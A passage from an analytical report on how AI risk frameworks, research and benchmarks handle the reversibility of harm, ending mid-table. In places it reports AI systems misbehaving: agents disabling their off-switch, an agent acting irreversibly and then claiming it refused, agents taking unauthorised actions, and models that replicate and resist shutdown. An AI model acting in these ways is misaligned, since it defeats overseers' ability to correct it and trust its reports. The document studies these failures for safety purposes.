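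The clause does prevent one bad argument. Suppose an AI system wrongly refuses a family housing support. Its developer might claim that the harm is trivial because an official can reverse the decision with a few clicks, even though the family may have spent the winter without a home. The clause rules out that claim if the refusal affected the family's fundamental rights. However, it also puts a rash that clears up in a week in the same group as a lost kidney. The Commission could still treat harms that are hard to reverse differently from those that are impossible to reverse, because the clause only classes them all as not *easily* reversible.

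The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, left this clause unchanged. It bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, if that is their purpose or a foreseeable result that the provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent. One stated reason is that such images can cause "serious lasting psychological and other harms". Because legislators made that judgement for the whole category, a regulator enforcing the ban does not need to show that a particular victim's distress will last.

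### A condition for close tracking

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses irreversibility to help decide which dangerous capabilities the company monitors most closely. OpenAI makes a capability a "Tracked Category" if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- *Plausible*: there is an identifiable way for the capability to lead to severe harm.
- *Measurable*: OpenAI can test for the capability.
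- *Severe*: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- *Net new*: people could not already bring about the outcome, at that scale or cost, without advanced AI.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or it is inevitable because there are no "feasible measures to remediate" it.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that these criteria identify risks the company should prepare for in advance. This helps explain why the last criterion covers both immediate harms and harms that have no remedy. In either case, waiting for the harm to occur before responding will not work.

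Because of the word "or", a sudden harm meets the criterion even if people can repair it afterwards. A harm fails the criterion only if it develops slowly and has a feasible remedy. If the deletion of hospital records immediately killed thousands of patients, it would meet the criterion in both countries, regardless of the backups.

Irremediability therefore matters mainly for slow harms, such as the gradual loss of a medical skill until nobody is left to teach it. But such a harm must still meet the other four criteria, including the severity threshold, which counts only deaths, grave injuries and money. Permanence cannot make up for falling below that threshold. If an AI system permanently took away people's say in how hospitals treat them, but killed or gravely injured nobody and cost little, the framework would not class the harm as severe.

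Once OpenAI has decided to track a capability, reversibility has little further influence. The company tests whether a model has reached a "High" threshold, which requires safeguards before release, or a "Critical" one, which requires them even during development. Both thresholds describe what a model can do. For example, a model reaches the High threshold for biological and chemical risks if it can meaningfully help novices make known weapons.

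The 2025 version separated several capabilities that OpenAI had previously grouped as "model autonomy". OpenAI made AI self-improvement a Tracked Category because it judged that there was a plausible, net new and "potentially irremediable" risk that AI capabilities might advance too quickly for people to manage the consequences. It put autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself and resists being shut down, in a lower group of "Research Categories", because its account of how that could cause harm was less developed. Irremediability therefore helped to get self-improvement tracked, but OpenAI also had to be able to explain how the harm would come about.

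These criteria may soon change. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the framework after its Astra model had come close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI was still using the framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to meet that threshold.

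### A separate attribute

In their taxonomy, Khan and Prithula rank eleven categories of harm by irreversibility and keep this ranking separate from the type of harm and its duration. They expect irreversibility and duration to each affect how serious a harm is, and argue that seriousness rises sharply when a harm is both irreversible and long-lasting. They have a future scoring system in mind but give no formula for combining the two.

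Khan and Prithula rank whole categories, which hides differences within each one. Environmental harm comes first, damage to physical infrastructure second and bodily harm third. Death is harder to reverse than a collapsed bridge, but it shares a category with minor injuries that heal. They also write that a loss of life can make infrastructure damage irreversible, which suggests that they count deaths in both categories. Digital harm comes seventh. They note that a backup may reverse a loss of data, but both countries' losses would still have the same rank. An assessor would have to rate each loss, rather than its category, to tell them apart.

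The entries for duration are harder to use because some of the notes beside them seem to belong to other categories. The note for physical infrastructure, for example, is about data breaches and software failures.

More usefully, Khan and Prithula compare how much irreversibility matters under eleven ethical theories. In their account, it matters greatly to utilitarians, who judge an action by its effects on everyone's welfare, because a permanent loss keeps reducing welfare. It is secondary for deontologists, who judge an action by whether it breaks a moral duty. On this view, a nurse who reads a patient's file out of curiosity has done wrong even if no harm follows. Khan and Prithula consider irreversibility central to environmental ethics, a minor factor in rights-based theories, and not decisive in natural law theory, which judges actions by whether they fit the natural purposes of human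 life.

Some of these summaries are too simple. A person who cares most about rights may well think a wrongful execution is worse than a wrongful imprisonment because an execution cannot be reversed. But the comparison shows an advantage of recording reversibility separately. A utilitarian and a deontologist can agree that nobody can restore the records and then give that fact different weights. If an assessor has already included reversibility in a single severity rating, neither can tell how much it affected the rating.

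### Frameworks that leave it out

OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. It is also the company's public summary of how it follows the EU code. The framework covers the four risks that the code requires every signatory to assess, so OpenAI did not need the code's contributing characteristics, including irreversibility, to select them. When deciding whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards, OpenAI considers "the scale and probability of harm". Two harms of the same scale and probability would therefore be rated equally, even if people could repair only one of them. An assessor could avoid this by reading "scale" to include how long a harm lasts, such as years without medical records, but the framework contains no instruction to do so.

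OpenAI therefore considers remedies when choosing which capabilities to track under its own policy, but does not list them among the factors for accepting a risk under its legal framework. The two documents also set very different thresholds for harm. The legal framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, whereas the *Preparedness Framework* starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. OpenAI says the *Preparedness Framework* reflects its own approach to the most serious risks and may define them differently from the law.

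Scales for past incidents can also omit reversibility. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, which classifies reported incidents, rates the magnitude of the harm but not whether anyone can undo it. Its makers acknowledge that it doesn't capture diffuse harms that build up across many events.

Adding a reversibility rating to each incident would not solve that second problem. Each week's shift of the hospital's bookings from telephone to app was easy to reverse, but only an assessment of the whole period would show that going back was becoming harder. HUDERIA addresses this under scope by directing assessors to consider a system's cumulative effects, including those on people it has not yet affected.

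### The placements compared

The last column of this table gives the effect of having no backup in the example of the two countries.

| Framework | Role of reversibility | Operative words | Does the missing backup matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe, HUDERIA | Part of severity | "pre-impact situation or equivalent" | Yes, but the team decides how much |
| Samwald and colleagues, identifying risks | A sign that a risk is systemic | "Difficult or impossible to reverse" | It is one reason to assess the risk |
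| Samwald and colleagues, estimating risks | Not specified | "probability and severity of harm" | The company decides |
| Samwald and colleagues, reporting incidents | Sets a deadline | "serious and irreversible disruption" | Yes, if the records are critical infrastructure |
| European Union, AI Act, Article 7(2) | A factor in listing high-risk uses | "easily corrigible or reversible" | No, if anyone's health, safety or rights suffered |
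| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | One way to meet a condition for tracking | "Instantaneous or irremediable" | Only if the harm is slow and meets the other criteria |
| Khan and Prithula | A separate attribute | "Irreversibility Rank" | No, because the whole category has one rank |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Not among the stated factors for accepting risk | "scale and probability of harm" | No, unless "scale" includes lasting effects |

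## How reversibility is measured and rated

Under HUDERIA, a team rates how far the people affected could return to their earlier situation, but must work out its own method for rating this. Computer scientists first tried to calculate reversibility from a complete model of an AI system's surroundings. Since language-model agents became common, researchers have mostly rated single actions instead, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

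### Counting the states an agent can no longer reach

A robot crossing a room should go round a vase rather than break it, but a robot making an omelette has to break eggs. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, used these examples to show why designers cannot simply forbid irreversible actions. They subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward at every step:

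reward − *β* × *d*

Here *d* measures how far the agent's surroundings have departed from a baseline, and *β* sets how heavily that departure counts. The penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by breaking the vase, but not the reward for the omelette, which the agent can't earn without breaking eggs.

One way to calculate *d* starts from reachability, which measures how easily the agent can get from state *x* to state *y*:

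*R*(*x*; *y*) = max E[*γ*ᴺ]

*N* is the number of steps from *x* to *y*, *γ* is a discount factor of at most 1, E is the expected value, and the maximum covers every strategy open to the agent. If *γ* is 1, *R* is the best chance of ever reaching *y*. If *γ* is 0.99, a state one step away scores 0.99 and a state 100 steps away scores 0.37.

The obvious penalty is 1 − *R*(current state; baseline), but it treats all irreversible changes alike. Breaking one vase already puts the baseline out of reach, so breaking a hundred costs the agent nothing more. Krakovna and colleagues therefore introduced relative reachability, which averages the loss over all |*S*| possible states *y*:

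*d* = (1/|*S*|) × Σ max(*R*(baseline; *y*) − *R*(current state; *y*), 0)

Suppose a robot works in a storeroom laid out as a three-by-three grid, with a box on the middle square. The robot can push the box but not pull it. From the middle, it can push the box to any of the nine squares. Once the box is against the middle of a wall, the robot can only slide it along that wall, so three positions remain possible. The box is stuck once it is in a corner. If *γ* is 1 and we count only the box's position, pushing it to the wall cuts off six of the nine states and gives a *d* of 0.67. Pushing it into a corner cuts off eight and gives 0.89.

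The simpler penalty is 1 in both cases, so it never changes where the robot leaves the box. With relative reachability, if the corner earns the robot 2 extra points, the robot leaves the box at the wall whenever *β* is more than 9.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. In their method, attainable utility preservation, designers supply a set of other goals, and the agent pays for any change in how well it could achieve each of them:

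penalty = Σ |*Qᵢ*(action) − *Qᵢ*(doing nothing)|

*Qᵢ* is the best total score the agent could expect on goal *i* after that choice. The agent maximises its reward minus *λ* × penalty / scale, where *λ* has the same role as *β* and the scale is usually the sum of the *Qᵢ* for doing nothing. Suppose the three other goals in the storeroom are to have the box in the middle, in the top left corner, or against the middle of the right-hand wall, each worth 1 point with no discount for time. Pushing the box to that wall rules out two of the goals, so the scaled penalty is 2/3. Pushing it on into the bottom right corner rules out all three, so the scaled penalty is 1.

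In tests on small grids, as few as five randomly generated goals were enough to make the agent avoid side effects. Turner and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between goals. A broken machine hinders almost any goal in a factory, so a penalty for losing the ability to do other things can protect the machine even if the designers never mentioned it.

Both methods measure what the *agent* could still do, which may be more than people could do. If a booking system could restore the hospital's old telephone menu at any time, the change would count as reversible, even if no staff member could restore the menu without the system.

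### How the baseline can make an agent block other people

The natural baseline is the starting state, before the agent has acted. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer and the agent only has to reach a nearby square. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent penalized for every departure from the starting state is penalized when the customer eats, even though it did not cause this. With this baseline, agents using either relative reachability or attainable utility learned to take the dish off the belt.

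A hospital agent with the same baseline might stop a clerk from shredding files that the law requires the hospital to destroy. The agent would then actively maintain lock-in, like the recommender that keeps opera out of Maya's feed.

Another baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The customer eats in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline causes a problem when the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off the end of the belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so keeping it intact counts as a departure from the baseline, and the agent continues to incur a penalty. In the tests, agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

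Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoided both failures, because the agent is penalized for each change only once, at the time it makes the change. This stepwise baseline requires a forecast of delayed effects, since a vase placed on a conveyor belt breaks only later. It also assumes that doing nothing is safe. A driving agent that does nothing on a winding road will crash, so spilling coffee in the car would look harmless by comparison.

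Designers also have to decide whether to penalise an agent for gaining abilities. A penalty for losses alone does not discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch, because doing so preserves its ability to achieve goals, which shutdown would end. Turner and colleagues therefore penalised gains as well. Their agent left the switch alone when it had a perfect model of its surroundings, but a version that learned without such a model still disabled it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also discourage an agent from making improvements that people want.

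### From grids to language-model agents

These experiments come from an earlier period of AI research, and their exact methods do not scale. Relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is impossible in a setting like a hospital, where nobody can list all the states. Even a world with only 10,000 states has 100 million pairs.

Researchers still use the idea of penalising departures from a cautious default. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to language-model agents by replacing the scores on other goals with ratings from overseers, such as smaller models. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes another approach, in which Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) had agents learn reversibility from the order of events. If a vase is always whole before it is broken and never the other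 way round, breaking it is probably irreversible.

Newer methods assess an agent's commands before it gives them. *POLAR* (2026) searches for an action that would undo a proposed one and scores the proposed action from 0 to 1. An action with a known inverse keeps its full weight. If a later action can only compensate, the score falls according to what remains lost, and an effect outside the system scores 0. A refund and an apology can therefore raise the score of an action that nobody can undo, so an assessor who wants to separate restoration from compensation would have to adjust the score.

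Other researchers test what agents do. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), 11 models each carried out 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. In 15.2 per cent of the 2,211 runs, the agent took an action the user had not authorised, such as changing the wrong item. This also happened in 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the user's goal, so checking only whether the task was finished would miss these actions. The rates measure whether actions were authorised, so they may include some that were easy to undo.

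*AgentAbstain* (2026) documents a worse failure, in which an agent takes an irreversible action and then says it refused. As with Replit's agent, people should check what happened instead of relying on the agent's account. Benchmarks such as *SecondChance* (2026) now test how reliably agents recover from errors.

### Five classes of action

An agent acts by calling tools, each of which might send an email, edit a file or query a database. Waghmare and Sufi drafted classes for 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software.

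| Class | What recovery would take | Suggested rule for the agent | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside | Act freely | 333 (62.1%) |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a full record of the earlier state | Act, then notify someone | 31 (5.8%) |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited cost, that reaches an acceptable equivalent | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | 18 (3.4%) |
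| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 (7.3%) |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing would work | Never act alone | 115 (21.5%) |

R1 requires all three conditions for exact restoration: a complete record, the authority to restore it, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. R3 is close to practical irreversibility.

Of the 203 tools that can change something, 57 per cent are in R4. This partly reflects caution, because the label describes the broadest effect a tool can have, and any deliberate message to an outsider counts as irreversible. A text reminding a patient of her appointment would be in R4, as would the publication of her diagnosis. The class measures only whether anyone can undo the action, not how much harm it does.

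To check the labels, Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. His ratings matched the draft for 75, were higher (less reversible) for 67, and were lower for six. These figures do not measure agreement between independent raters, because Sufi is one of the paper's two authors and, for 139 of the tools, he approved in batches ratings that an AI system had proposed. AI had also helped produce the draft labels. Waghmare and Sufi planned a study with three raters but did not carry it out.

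Sufi kept 28 of the 34 R0 labels and 30 of the 34 R4 labels, but only 17 of the 80 in between. He kept just one of the 31 R1 labels, moving 15 of those tools to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. It may be fairly easy to recognise an action that changes nothing or one that nobody can undo. Rating the middle classes depends on who is available to carry out the recovery and whether an outsider might have noticed the change, which a tool's description rarely makes clear. Mistakes about R1 matter most, because it is the only class in which the agent may change something without asking first.

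Ratings can also go out of date. In the file tests, restoring a saved copy erased a colleague's later edit. A more cautious rule, which restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since, kept the colleague's work but left the agent's mistake for a person to fix. In a Git test, when a colleague had made a commit after the agent's, the usual undo command removed the colleague's commit from the project's history and left the agent's. That command could reverse the agent's action only until someone else continued the work, so an R1 rating should include how long it holds and what would end it.

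The five classes also led to about as many interruptions as a simple rule that separates reading from writing. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recordings of 1,209 harmless runs by an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their rules would have required approval 1,904 times, and the simple rule 1,895 times. In 29 runs, the researchers could link a successful attack to a particular action. Their rules would have paused all 29 of those actions, and the simple rule would have paused 18. The whole difference came from treating the retrieval of a web page as a possible leak.

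### Changing only the reversibility of an action

Agents that take reversibility into account should behave more cautiously when a mistake would be permanent. Testing this requires two situations that differ only in whether a mistake can be undone. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) built such situations from 157 recordings of agents at work. They cut each recording off where the agent faced a risky decision and then rewrote the circumstances.

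To vary reversibility, a rewrite might replace a tool that keeps deleted files recoverable with one that erases them. The user's request and the agent's earlier steps stay word for word the same. Harm intensity (how bad the action's direct result is) and scale (how many people or things it directly affects) also stay the same. Three AI models compared each rewrite with the original, and the researchers kept it only if a majority found that only the intended property had changed. Under this scheme, permanently deleting unimportant temporary files is highly irreversible but does no serious damage.

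People who checked early versions found that changing one property sometimes changed another. To keep the properties separate, the researchers then tightened the definitions and generated each rewrite directly from the original rather than from an earlier rewrite.

The final set has 1,249 items, of which 112 vary reversibility. Twenty models produced the next step for each item, and a panel of three AI judges decided whether it was safe. When the agent could not carry out the request safely, leading models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 acted unsafely in 27 to 40 per cent of cases, compared with 58 to 83 per cent for most other open-weight models. When a safe way existed, the leading models acted unsafely in 5 to 7 per cent of cases. Newer models have since replaced these. The judges are also imperfect, since a similar panel of five agreed with human reviewers on 66 of 84 safety decisions.

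For reversibility itself, the evidence is thin. Shang and colleagues print average rates of unsafe action for four of the six properties, across a selection of the models, on items with no safe way to do the task:

| Property made worse | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| Oversight | 60% |
| Scale | 57% |
| Vulnerability of the target | 41% |
| Harm intensity | 38% |

The researchers plot the result for reversibility in a chart but give no figure for it. They describe the averages for oversight and scale as the highest, so the average for reversibility should be no higher than 57 per cent. Even an exact average would not show whether the models responded to irreversibility, because the researchers varied each property in a different set of situations. Showing that requires comparing each rewrite with its original. They report this comparison only for oversight, where 45 of 86 safe decisions became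 unsafe, and for scale, where 14 of 78 did.

One example suggests that irreversibility alone does not stop these models. A user asks an agent to send a file of customers' names, emails and phone numbers to an outside marketing agency. Nobody can undo the disclosure once the agency has the file. When the user asked the agent to check for sensitive data first, eight of nine models held back. When the user approved the transfer in advance and was then unavailable, all nine sent the file. The disclosure was equally irreversible in both cases, so the change in oversight must explain the difference.

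### How often agents act irreversibly

The share of tools that can take irreversible actions is a poor guide to how often agents take them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers' use of the company's models through its public API in late 2025 and early 2026. About 0.8 per cent of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. In 80 per cent of the calls, agents appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

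Anthropic's own model, Claude, made these ratings. For privacy reasons, the company's staff could not inspect the underlying data, though they checked the method against internal data where possible. Some of the actions may have been simulated. Sampling by call gives extra weight to jobs with many small steps, and almost half of the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit the same file dozens of times. The rate could be much higher for agents that mostly write to patients.

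If 0.8 per cent of an agent's calls were irreversible and it made 200 calls a day, it would take an average of 1.6 irreversible actions a day, or about 580 a year. Most might be harmless emails, and an assessor cannot tell from the rate alone how many mattered.

A more basic limitation of the study for anyone concerned with lock-in is that Anthropic could analyse these calls only individually, not as parts of longer sequences. The other 99.2 per cent therefore includes every small, reversible step that may have contributed to a larger change that people would struggle to undo.

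### Indicators of lock-in

Adding up the ratings of single actions would not solve this. If an agent edits 50,000 unrelated files and keeps a copy of each, someone can still restore any of them. If it changes one default setting on a hospital's booking page, which is just as easy to reverse, so many patients may move to the app that the hospital closes its telephone line. The difference lies in how the surroundings change, so an assessor has to measure them too.

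Suppose 10,000 patients book by telephone when the hospital's system starts moving them to the app. Each week, it moves half a per cent of those who still book by telephone. Every six months, the hospital works out what it would take to reverse the change.

| | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients moved to the app | 1,200 | 2,300 | 3,200 | 4,100 |
| Cost of moving them back | £12,000 | £46,000 | £128,000 | £328,000 |
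| Cost per patient | £10 | £20 | £40 | £80 |
| Normal day's bookings that staff can handle with the system off | 95% | 80% | 45% | 15% |
| Clerks who can book unaided, out of 20 | 18 | 13 | 7 | 3 |

The number of patients who move falls from 50 in the first week to about 30 in the last, so someone who watched only the system's actions would see less happening over time. Over the same two years, the cost of going back keeps rising.

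That exit cost is the most direct indicator of lock-in, and its trend matters more than its level. If the cost per patient had stayed at £10, going back after two years would cost £41,000, with the increase due only to the number of patients. The other £287,000 comes from each patient becoming harder to move, for instance because the hospital has let its telephone staff go. An estimate should also include the time needed and the number of organisations that would have to act together, since 200 clinics may find it harder to agree on going back than to pay for it.

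Exit costs are easy to get wrong. A manager who likes the app may overstate the cost of leaving it, and a vendor who wants to win a contract may understate it. The hospital could ask an outside firm for a binding quote, or move one small department back and record what it spends. Even an accurate figure shows only that leaving has become harder, not that patients are worse off.

Testing a fallback gives better evidence than estimating how well it would work. The hospital could switch the booking system off for a day and count how many bookings staff complete without it. It should run this test on both busy and quiet days, with little warning, because a team with a month to prepare will do better than it would in a real failure. To test data recovery, the hospital could restore a backup and check that the earlier records return and that nobody's later work disappears.

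A few successes do not establish that a fallback is reliable. If the hospital runs a drill every month for a year and all twelve succeed, the results are still compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a fallback that fails about one time in five. The drills are also weak evidence about longer failures, because staff who can cope for a day may be exhausted after a week.

The *share of staff who can do the task unaided* often gives an earlier warning than the drills, because a few skilled people can get a whole team through a day's drill. Managers should measure it by having staff do the work without the system, not by asking them whether they could. For some skills this takes a lot of data. Researchers would need about 820 unaided examinations before the change and as many after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall as large as the one in the Polish colonoscopy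 study, so a single clinic may have to pool its results with others. The clinic should also count the people who can teach the skill and record how long training takes.

These indicators don't show whether the system itself is keeping the change in place. To test this, the hospital could persuade 400 patients to go back to the telephone and randomly assign half to keep getting the booking system's reminders and half to get neutral reminders from a clerk. If patients returned to the app at half a per cent a week, about 24 of the 200 getting the system's reminders would be using it again after six months. If hardly any of the clerk's patients had returned to the app, the hospital would need to change the system before spending money on persuading more patients to go back to the telephone. If just as many had returned, something else would be the cause, perhaps long waits on the telephone, and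 changing the system's reminders would not help.

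## Should reversibility be a separate axis of severity?

Suppose the hospital has done this measuring and found that moving its patients back to the telephone would cost £328,000. Its risk assessment form has a box for severity and a box for likelihood, and the figure fits in neither. One remedy is to give reversibility its own axis, which means scoring it as a separate dimension. The argument for doing so has four premises:

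- Reversibility can vary while magnitude and likelihood stay the same.
- It changes what people should do about a risk.
- Someone who sees only a combined score cannot tell how reversible the harm is.
- Assessors can rate reversibility well enough for the rating to be useful.

If all four are true, an assessment should record reversibility separately. This does not imply that it should also score reversibility numerically and multiply that score by the other ratings.

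### Testing the premises

Reversibility can vary while the other properties of a harm stay the same. For example, two hospitals can suffer the same data deletion equally often even if only one has a backup. Shang and colleagues relied on this when they rewrote agents' tasks to change one property at a time, though they left combinations of changes to later work.

Real risks can worsen on several axes at once. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) simulate a customer-service agent that attackers sometimes manipulate. An attack makes harmful actions more likely, widens their reach and makes recovery less likely. Multiplying the averages of these factors gives an expected loss of $838 per customer session, but the average in the simulation is $1,775. Although the figures are illustrative, the same underestimate will occur wherever one event makes every factor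 worse. An assessor who rates each axis for an ordinary day will therefore underestimate the severity of harm on the worst days.

Reversibility changes what people should do about a harm, but only when the harm is large enough to matter. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes risks along seven dimensions, such as whether anyone intends the harm, and lists the safety measures that suit each. Reversibility is not one of the seven, but it would qualify, because a hospital can spend money on alarms and backups for harms it can reverse but has to prevent the ones it can't. A hospital also can't unsend a text with a typing error, but it doesn't need special precautions against sending one.

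A combined severity score can hide whether a harm is irreversible, but that isn't enough to justify a separate axis. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, use a severity scale adapted from Britain's National Health Service. Its top level, "very high", covers death, multiple permanent injuries or irreversible health effects, and impacts on many patients, so a reader can't tell from the rating alone which of these the assessor had in mind. A sentence explaining the rating would solve that problem without another score.

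The premise about ratings is the weakest. When Waghmare and Sufi tried to classify agents' tools by reversibility, the extremes were much easier to agree on than the middle. Their labels differed from labels derived from tool makers' published hints for 118 of 481 tools, but for only 61 of those would the difference change whether an agent must ask for approval. Neither set of labels is a proven standard, so the comparison does not measure accuracy, but it does suggest that assessors will agree more often on a yes-or-no question than on a five-point scale.

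### When only prevention works

Nagaraj and Lee make the strongest version of the claim that irreversibility changes what people should do. They prove that, under certain assumptions, no amount of review or recovery can make up for a lack of prevention. By prevention they mean making an action impossible, for example by never giving the agent permission to transfer money abroad.

Their example has a limit on losses: in the worst 1 per cent of sessions, the average loss must not exceed $2,500. Under the worst attack they consider, just over 0.59 per cent of sessions include an irreversible transfer of at least $50,000. Those sessions make up just over 59 per cent of the worst 1 per cent, so the average loss there is at least about $29,700. If *θ* is the smallest irreversible loss, *p* the probability that it occurs, and *t* the share of sessions that counts as the worst, the general form is:

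average loss in the worst sessions ≥ *θ* × min(1, *p*/*t*)

This formula doesn't include spending on review and recovery, so a designer can find out before building a system that it needs prevention. The average in the simulation is even higher, at $147,979, because most of the irreversible transfers are much larger than $50,000.

The proof has four assumptions:

- Total harm is a sum of parts, and each control shrinks a part by a predictable fraction.
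- More review and recovery shrink the recoverable parts towards zero.
- Neither review nor recovery has any effect on the irreversible part, which only prevention reduces.
- The limit concerns the average of the worst cases, and the designer checks it against a finite list of attacks.

The result depends mostly on the assumption that review and recovery do nothing about the irreversible part. This is true of recovery by definition, but whether it is true of review depends on the system's design. If a clerk must approve each transfer before it goes out, review can stop an irreversible action. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge this and say that prevention then becomes partly replaceable. If review blocks a share *q* of such transfers, the paper's lower bound falls to 1 − *q* times its former value.

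On these figures, reviewers would have to block about 98.3 per cent of these transfers to meet the limit, even if every other loss were zero. Reviewers in the simulation stop 90 per cent of the harmful actions they check, so even if they checked every transfer, the average loss would be about $14,800, almost six times the limit. A hospital that relies on clerks to stop irreversible actions should therefore measure how many they stop, including on busy days and when someone is trying to deceive them.

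The number of sessions matters too. In another part of the simulation, review alone leaves about 6.6 irreversible losses per 10,000 sessions, so a company with a million sessions a year would suffer about 660 a year.

### Objections to a separate axis

One objection to a separate axis is that it counts duration twice, as in the example of thirty years without a kidney. Leaving duration out of the magnitude rating solves this. Nagaraj and Lee avoid the problem by instead calculating severity as magnitude × (1 − recoverability). Recoverability is the chance of detecting the harm in time, multiplied by the chance of repairing it once detected. If these chances are 80 and 75 per cent, recoverability is 60 per cent, and a harm of magnitude 100 has a severity of 40. An assessor who uses this formula has already counted reversibility and should not score it again.

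Rating reversibility separately also lets readers apply their own ethical weights. For example, a reader might give extra weight to irreversible harm when it falls on the least advantaged, as Khan and Prithula say John Rawls's theory of justice does.

Disagreement between raters is a problem for every axis, and multiplying ratings makes it worse. Suppose the right rating on each axis is 3, and any assessor may be one level too high or too low. With two axes, the product can be anywhere from 4 to 16, a fourfold range. With three axes, it can be anywhere from 8 to 64, an eightfold range. An assessment can still include an uncertain rating, but this is a reason not to multiply by it.

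A rating of reversibility also depends on safeguards that may disappear. If the hospital stops paying for its backups, a deletion that was easy to reverse becomes permanent. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a report on AI systems that escape human control, argues that a system's risk profile changes whenever its capabilities, permissions or setting change. Claims that something is irreversible can also go out of date. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) proves that a cost-minimising firm will never return a task to a particular employee once AI does it at a lower risk-adjusted cost. The proof assumes that the employee's costs, the firm's constraints and the cost of switching stay fixed, so training the employee or passing a new law could reverse the result.

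Likelihood ratings have the same weakness, since the chance of a burglary depends on whether somebody locks the door. Writing the condition into the rating fixes both problems. If the hospital records "Reversible while nightly backups run and staff have restored one within the past three months" instead of just "1", it can see from the rating when it needs a new assessment.

The objection about bias towards the status quo is harder to answer. An axis that penalises irreversible harm could discourage any change, even though waiting can do irreversible harm too. The axis applies in principle to harm from waiting, but in practice people fill in an assessment when a manager proposes something new, and nobody fills one in for carrying on as before. A hospital can correct for this by requiring every assessment to include a row for doing nothing, with its own ratings.

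### The faults of risk matrices

Adding an axis to a risk matrix also means building on a tool with known faults. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) identifies four. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare perhaps fewer than one in ten pairs of hazards. They can give a smaller risk the higher rating. Their categories are a poor basis for deciding where to spend money. Their inputs need so much interpretation that two people may give the same risks opposite ratings.

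The second fault is worst when severe harms are rare and mild ones common. Suppose a matrix scores severity and frequency from 0 to 1 and counts anything above 0.5 as high. It rates a risk medium if one of the two is high, and low if neither is. Suppose also that each harm's frequency is 0.75 minus its severity. A harm with severity 0.1 then has frequency 0.65, so the matrix rates it medium, but its expected loss (severity times frequency) is only 0.065. A harm with severity 0.35 has frequency 0.4, so the matrix rates it low, although its expected loss is 0.14, more than twice as much. In this example every medium risk has a smaller expected loss than every low one, so a hospital would set better priorities by choosing at random than by using the matrix.

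Vatanpour and colleagues checked whether this happens with real data. They took 12 infections that blood transfusions could have spread in Canada between 1987 and 1996, and confirmed that the more severe ones were generally rarer. The matrix nevertheless put the infections in the right order. Errors appeared only when the researchers added four invented infections that fitted the pattern in the data. The matrix rated two of these as medium risks, although their calculated risk was far below that of a real virus it rated low. Even with the real infections, the matrix lost detail, since the largest risk it rated low was 1,000 times the smallest. Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that people should keep using matrices, but to inform decisions rather than drive them.

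A third axis for reversibility would separate some risks that now share a cell, such as the two hospitals' deletions. It would not fix the other faults of risk matrices. The pattern that makes matrices misleading may also be common with AI agents, because people tend to let agents take reversible actions freely and restrict irreversible ones.

Even with better scores, working down a ranked list may not reduce risk the most when the benefits of different measures overlap (Cox, 2009, *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*). Suppose the hospital can afford two of three measures. Either of two backup systems would reduce its risk by 9 points on its own, and a telephone team would reduce it by 5. A ranking puts both backups first. But if they protect the same records, the second adds only 1 point, so buying both reduces the risk by 10, while one backup and the telephone team would reduce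 it by 14.

### Five designs and three risks

An assessor can account for reversibility in at least five ways. They can count it as part of severity, multiply by it as a third axis, use it as a gate, estimate the probability that people will not recover, or report it in a profile of ratings without combining them. A gate changes the required response when a condition holds but does not change the score.

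Suppose an assessor rates three risks from 1 to 5 for magnitude, likelihood and irreversibility. Risk A is the loss of the hospital's records with a working backup, rated 4, 3 and 1. Risk B is the same loss with no backup, rated 4, 3 and 5. Risk C is a typing error in a text message that nobody can unsend, rated 1, 5 and 5. The gate requires senior managers' approval when magnitude is at least 3 and irreversibility is at least 4. Suppose also that the backup fails one time in twenty, which gives the probability of non-recovery for Risk A.

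| Design | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
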